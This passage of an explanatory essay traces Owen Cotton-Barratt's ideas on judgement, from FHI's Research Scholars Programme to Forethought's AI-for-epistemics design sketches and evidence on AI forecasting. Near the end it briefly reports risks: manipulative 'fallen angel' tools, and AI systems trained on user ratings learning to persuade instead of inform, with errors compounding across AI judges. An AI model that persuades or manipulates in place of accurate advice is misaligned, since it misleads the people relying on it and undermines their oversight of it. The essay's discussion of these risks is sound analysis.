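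His advice for beginners does not cover fields that lack agreed measures of progress. He gave the example of choosing which causes to work on, where he said he was more confused about the right advice. This gap matters because that choice is among the strategic questions he considered most important. People learn little from acting on their own views in such fields, which by his criteria is a reason to defer, but the lack of feedback also makes it hard to know whom to defer to.

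A commenter called Emrik suggested that how much people defer to others should depend on their role. Those making high-stakes decisions should use all the evidence they can get, including other people's opinions. Experts should be very reluctant to adopt one another's opinions, so that a survey of them remains informative. "Explorers" should investigate neglected ideas even if this makes them less accurate on average. Emrik also warned that experts on existential risk were probably selected partly for their beliefs. Cotton-Barratt called the comment "awesome", without implying he agreed with all of it.

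Forecasting research supports part of this approach. Todd reported that the average of many forecasts is better than most individuals' forecasts, which is relevant to meta-level judgement. But he noted that someone still has to do the thinking that makes the average well informed.

### The Research Scholars Programme

Cotton-Barratt had already tried to develop people's judgement in practice. Sandberg (2024) recalled in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the institute launched the Research Scholars Programme in 2018 because many job applicants were too focused on narrow topics. The two-year programme paid its scholars a salary. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Research Scholars Programme* page, it aimed to develop people's skill at choosing actions for their overall effects, including effects on the long-term future, and to give them space to use it.

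Scholars kept most of their time for their own projects. They could also join up to four six-week research projects a year, each with a supervisor, and they worked on a larger project in the second year. Each scholar met a personal adviser every fortnight and chose an advisory board that reviewed their work every quarter. Cotton-Barratt thought one of the most useful parts of the programme was the company of people with similar goals, who could challenge ideas and point out mistakes. Most of these arrangements closely follow his advice on heuristics, since they gave scholars experience of choosing projects and feedback from people who knew their situation.

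About 11 of the 19 scholars described their experiences in *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like* (2020). Many valued the freedom, and some struggled with it. One had studied mathematics, where it was possible to tell whether a proof was valid, but on the programme often had too little experience or guidance to know whether a paper was good or whether progress was fast enough. Another thought the programme helped much more with personal growth and "soft skills" than with career or altruistic impact.

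Asked in 2020 how he measured the programme's impact, Cotton-Barratt said the organisers looked at what scholars did next and how useful their work was, and formed their own impressions of how much the programme had helped. They also asked scholars how useful they had found it and what they would otherwise have done, and compared them with people who had narrowly missed joining. The programme took only 9 of about 150 applicants in its first round and 10 of about 250 in its second, so many scholars would probably have done well anyway. This made the comparison the most valuable of the methods, but with so few people, only a very large effect could have been distinguished from chance.

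He had no plans to publish any of this because, with so few scholars, it was hard to protect their privacy, though he liked the idea of releasing summaries later. He said that if the programme failed, the scholars might still do fairly good work, but less than they would have done elsewhere, perhaps because ordinary academic pressure is surprisingly motivating or because the programme had become too inward-looking.

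The first ten scholars left that autumn. Eight let the Future of Humanity Institute announce their plans in *Next steps for departing research scholars*. Three took up or continued in roles at the institute, and Gooen received a $200,000 grant to run a new organisation, the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute. Scholars also worked on a forecasting project that advised governments during the COVID-19 pandemic and co-wrote papers on AI and biological risks. The record is impressive, but it doesn't show how much the programme improved anyone's judgement.

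The programme did not last long enough for a better test. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020, and Sandberg wrote that this eventually led to the loss of its junior researchers. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Cotton-Barratt, who founded the programme, had said it was mainly intended to have effects about 40 years away, so its most important results would not have been visible until around 2060.

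Similar programmes have not provided the missing evidence. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, an audit of 17 programmes that train people to work on AI safety, found that none had published results for a comparison group of any kind. Those that considered what participants would have done without the programme had only asked the participants.

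## How do these ideas connect to his later work on AI for epistemics?

Cotton-Barratt's recent work is in AI for epistemics, a field that uses AI to help people and societies find out what is true and reason well. His work is about AI tools that could help far more people make decisions than the Research Scholars Programme could.

### From truthful AI to design sketches

*Truthful AI* (2021), which he wrote with Owain Evans and others, was an early step. It proposes ways to judge whether an AI system has produced a "negligent falsehood", roughly a false statement that the system should have been able to recognise as probably untrue. It also considers which institutions could hold AI systems to this standard.

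By March 2025 his attention had moved to what people could do with AI's help. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), he and Lizka Vaintrob argued that people worried about existential risk should speed up the most useful AI applications instead of waiting for the market to supply them. In their view, getting a protective tool even a few months sooner could matter if it then arrives before the danger it protects against. They thought perhaps 30% of people in the field should focus on this. They also suggested collecting examples of people's mistakes so that developers could train AI systems to help others avoid them. This is close to his 2020 advice to learn heuristics from what went badly, but here an AI system would learn from the mistakes.

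A series of "design sketches" followed between December 2025 and April 2026, written with Vaintrob, Oly Sourbut and, in most cases, Rose Hadshar. Each sketch describes a possible tool, how it might work and the obstacles to it. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) on "angels-on-the-shoulder", tools that help individuals make choices they will later endorse, makes the central argument. It says that people decide worse than they could because learning takes effort, gathering information takes resources, and pressure leads them away from their own values. Many serious errors, such as signing a contract without reading the small print, are therefore avoidable, and near-term AI could prevent some of them.

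Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) argues that this is urgent because humanity is about to make important decisions about advanced AI with very little foresight. It compares the situation to landing on an unknown planet and opening the airlock without knowing whether there is air outside.

The authors don't estimate how many errors are unforced. They describe decisions that look obviously bad "in retrospect", but some may have been reasonable given what people knew at the time. The argument is strongest for cases like the contract, where the information was available and nobody looked at it.

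### Comparing the tools with the components

The matches in the last column of this table are inferences from what the tools would do, because Forethought's sketches do not present the tools as parts of the 2020 scheme. In August 2026, a mirror of the EA Forum listed no Forethought article among the posts that link to *"Good judgement" and its components*. The forecasting tool comes from Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) on strategic awareness, and the last two tools come from its *Design Sketches* (2025) on collective epistemics.

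| Tool | What it would do | Closest part of the 2020 scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Ambient superforecasting | Answer an everyday question about the future with a probability | Understanding of the world |
| Personalised learning | Design a course around the gaps in someone's knowledge | Understanding of the world |
| Deep briefing | Set out the facts, options and trade-offs for a decision | Understanding of the world |
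| Reflection scaffolding | Ask probing questions about a tricky situation, as a coach might | Feedback from an experienced adviser |
| Guardian angel | Warn someone who is about to do something they may regret | Feedback from an experienced adviser |
| Reliability tracking | Rate the past claims, predictions and promises of public figures | Meta-level judgement |
| Provenance tracing | Follow a claim back to the evidence behind it | Meta-level judgement |

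The authors themselves draw one similar distinction when they introduce reflection scaffolding. They say that some regretted decisions come from how people "orient" and not from a lack of information. But by this they mostly mean emotions and values, which are not the same as rules of thumb.

The match between reliability tracking and meta-level judgement is closer. A reliability tracker would collect a person's public statements, sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and check them against primary sources and later events. It would then give a rating for each type. It might show that someone is accurate about one topic but regularly overpromises on another. A decision-maker choosing between advisers needs this kind of record. Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and a few hundred dollars.

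Provenance tracing would help people notice when two perspectives share a source, as the spreadsheet and the marketer might in the advert example. It would trace each perspective back to its origin and detect circular citations.

Neither tool would help much with advisers on the long-run future, who have no track record to check. The authors expect most of the benefit to come from changed incentives, since public figures have less reason to make a false claim if they know it will damage their rating. This partly answers the worry that an epistemic system can go wrong even when its members reason well, because the tools would change the system as well as the people in it.

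### How deep briefing and guardian angels would work

Suppose the director of a charity is deciding whether to open an office abroad. A deep briefing system would begin by asking what the decision involves and what matters to the director. It would read relevant emails and files and do some preliminary research.

Next it would look for precedents, work out who has a stake in the decision and how much power they have, and estimate what might happen. It would generate options, look for weak points in them and try to improve them. It would find important missing information if that was easy, and otherwise add "find out more" to the options. It would also assess the options from several perspectives.

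Finally, it would write a short brief on the best options and the trade-offs between them, with a level of confidence for each point. The director could expand any section, or change an assumption and rerun the analysis.

The director would still make the decision. Forethought says that, at least to begin with, the system does not need to know exactly how to balance the conclusions of its different analyses, because a person will check them. In the terms of the 2020 notes, it would supply the perspectives and leave the meta-level judgement to the user. However, a system that chooses which options go at the top of the brief does some of the weighing itself.

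A guardian angel would run in the background while someone used email, chat and documents. It would take in recent messages, their recipients, the user's calendar and earlier commitments, and keep this information on the user's device where possible. It would look for common pitfalls, such as legal, financial or personal ones, and for signs that the user was tired or in a hurry. Depending on how serious the problem seemed, it might do nothing, show a subtle visual cue, ask a gentle question or give an explicit warning. Users could also let it alert someone they trust.

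The authors suggest starting with products such as a guard against heated emails, which might propose a calmer version or a delay. It would help users wait until morning even if they never developed the self-control to do so on their own.

Cotton-Barratt's 2020 advice was for people who wanted to develop their own judgement through practice and good company, whereas the tools are for anyone with a decision to make, including people with no interest in judgement as a subject. In an interview about the sketches, he and Hadshar also discussed moving from individual tools to what the Forethought summary calls "background infrastructure" for society's decisions.

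The authors also suggest that "catching silly mistakes" might be a better frame than "enhancing human judgement", because people may find a guardian angel paternalistic and refuse to trust it. The humbler description also fits the tool better, since a program that spots a wrong recipient prevents a mistake without improving the sender's judgement.

The goal has changed too. In 2020 Cotton-Barratt mostly meant "globally good" judgement, whereas the tools in the sketches are meant to help people make decisions they endorse by their own lights. The authors acknowledge that such decisions can be bad for the world. They lean towards thinking the tools would be beneficial overall, but warn that forecasting and scenario tools could help schemers and let those who can pay for the most computing power outmanoeuvre everyone else.

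### Difficulties and risks

Deep briefing depends on reliable analysis and on context that people often find hard to put into words. Forethought notes that large language models (LLMs) give standard advice easily but do worse when a situation is unusual and the details matter. They have a similar problem in forecasting, where they often fail to detect that a question is unlike anything in their training, and some of the most important questions are of this kind. Scenario planning is harder still, because nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. Cotton-Barratt thought people needed good judgement most in these conditions.

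The authors worry about manipulative versions of the tools, which they call "fallen angels", and about slow adoption. People with fixed beliefs may gain the most from a tool that questions them but be the least willing to use it. The authors think this could matter especially for decision-makers in governments and AI companies, whose blind spots affect everyone else.

In April 2026, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar described the wider risks in Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly*. People who hand their thinking over to AI may lose the ability to think critically. They may trust a poor tool because it came first, or one that is biased in ways they can't detect. Governments and companies could also use AI for propaganda or surveillance.

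The article's main argument is that these effects reinforce themselves. Good tools and information make it easier to recognise other good tools, and bad ones make it harder. In the past, distorting what a society believed took a lot of human effort, and people had time to adapt. AI could make it take less effort and happen too fast for people to adapt. If so, the quality of the early tools matters a great deal. The article supports this argument with historical examples and plausible mechanisms, not measurements.

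Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, which Cotton-Barratt wrote with Lukas Finnveden the same month, considers what happens when AI does most of the building of these tools. Anyone with enough computing power could then build powerful ones quickly. The hard part would be getting people to trust the right tools, and making sure the tools are accurate where accuracy is difficult to check. For example, developers might train a system to produce explanations that users find helpful. If users can't tell a clear explanation from a merely satisfying one, the system may learn to be persuasive instead of accurate.

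If a second AI system judges the first, that judge must itself be judged. A similar regress arises in deciding how far to trust the marketer. Small errors in the first judge could grow as each system helps to train the next.

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden propose several precautions. Researchers could start collecting human judgements about what wise decisions look like, since this takes time that AI can't easily shorten. Developers could open their tools to audit, so that people can settle disputes about which ones to trust. Organisations with good incentives but little money could evaluate tools that others build. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden also want people to start using some tools before they are very good. They recognise that this could entrench a bad tool, but argue that some tool will have a first-mover advantage in any case.

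A reader on LessWrong objected that *AI for AI for Epistemics* might give AI companies or politicians the impression that the problem was manageable, and wanted an explicit warning that the measures it proposed would still leave a risk of catastrophic philosophical error. One of the authors replied that proposing helpful steps does not imply they are sufficient, and agreed that a good outcome would depend partly on luck.

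### How well AI systems forecast

Forecasting is the part of this programme with the most evidence, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. The usual human standard is the "superforecaster", a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Until recently, AI systems were clearly worse than the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The test for a difference gave a p-value of 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, which is quite compatible with equal accuracy.

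The benchmark is weakened because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed measure of human skill. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute itself accepts that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time.

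The other weakness is in the questions drawn from prediction markets, which give forecasters the current market price. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) analysed 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found that, after correcting for the number of tests, none reliably beat this price. The superforecasters' median forecast did not beat it either. A forecaster can therefore score well on these questions by staying close to the market price, without adding much insight.

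A live contest avoids the problem of the old baseline. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. On a scale where zero is a tie, the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. The last gap is too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Individually, though, four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

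These results are mostly about predicting what will happen. Understanding the world, as Cotton-Barratt described it, also includes knowing what difference an action would make, and it is less clear how well AI does this. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions.

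Some evidence from economics is more encouraging. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested AI predictions of 3,068 measured effects from 39 papers and concluded that the predictions could usefully inform policy and research. Decision-makers often have no trial to consult, so AI only has to improve on the guesses they would otherwise make.

Forecasts about AI itself are an exception to this progress. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, that year, and it solved one within months. This is a problem for tools meant to guide decisions about advanced AI.

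### Do the tools build judgement or replace practice?

A good forecast helps only if people use it well. The largest relevant experiment is *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), in which 991 people answered six forecasting questions with an AI assistant available throughout. One group's assistant gave high-quality advice, another's was designed to be overconfident and ignore base rates (how often similar events happen), and a control group's used a weaker model that made no numerical predictions. The first two assistants each improved accuracy by 24–28% compared with the control. When the researchers excluded one unusual question, the gains were 41% with the high-quality assistant and 29% with the overconfident one.

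This is a bigger gain than the 10% or so from the Good Judgment Project's training, although the experiments differ too much for a direct comparison. Surprisingly, even deliberately poor advice helped. The conversation itself may have made people think harder, or the assistant may have supplied useful facts along with its bad estimates. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the experiment did not isolate the cause. The experiment also measured only what people could do with an assistant at hand. Researchers would have to test them again later without the assistant to find out whether their own judgement had improved or weakened.

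How people use AI may matter as much as whether they use it. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) studied 78 people in 26 teams of three, 14 of which had access to an LLM. Some participants adopted the model's answer with little reasoning of their own, some used it to check an initial guess, and some went back and forth with it. The skills people brought with them predicted the results better than the model's benchmark scores did. But participants weren't assigned these styles, and the more skilled ones tended to use different styles from the less skilled, so the study can't show that teaching someone a better style would make them more accurate.

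Better predictions do not always lead to better decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes earlier research in which AI support improved forecasts of product demand and reduced waste, but lowered total sales. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, the business understood the world better but had not gained good judgement about how to use that understanding.

Whether a tool builds judgement probably depends on its design. Personalised learning would teach people directly. In reflection scaffolding, the user would do most of the talking and the system would respond with questions, much as a good mentor might. It is less clear whether a guardian angel would build judgement, because it gives immediate feedback but also prevents the mistakes people would otherwise learn from. Someone who accepts each warning without asking why will learn little from it, so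 Cotton-Barratt's advice to "defer-but-question" would suit users of these tools too.

Widespread use could also make people's mistakes more alike. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* reports that combining forecasts works best when the forecasters make different errors. Advisers who all prepare with the same briefing system would therefore be less likely to catch one another's mistakes.

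Another approach is to improve the judgement of the AI systems themselves. In separate work, *Imagining and Building Wise Machines*, Johnson and colleagues (2026) divide wisdom into object-level strategies, such as heuristics, and metacognitive strategies, such as recognising the limits of one's knowledge, and want AI systems to have both. Their metacognitive strategies govern the use of the object-level ones, so they closely resemble Cotton-Barratt's meta-level judgement, though he uses "object-level" for judgement about a particular domain. The skills they want could address the main weakness limiting his tools, which is that AI systems often fail to recognise when a question is beyond them.

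*Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence* suggests that an AI adviser that reasons well enough might recognise uncontrolled AI self-improvement as dangerous and advise people against it. But a reader of *AI for AI for Epistemics* pointed out that good research depends largely on reasoning well, so improving AI's reasoning would also make it more capable. The reader doubted that reasoning and capability rise in exact proportion. If they rise nearly together, building wiser AI advisers would also make the decisions people want their help with arrive sooner.
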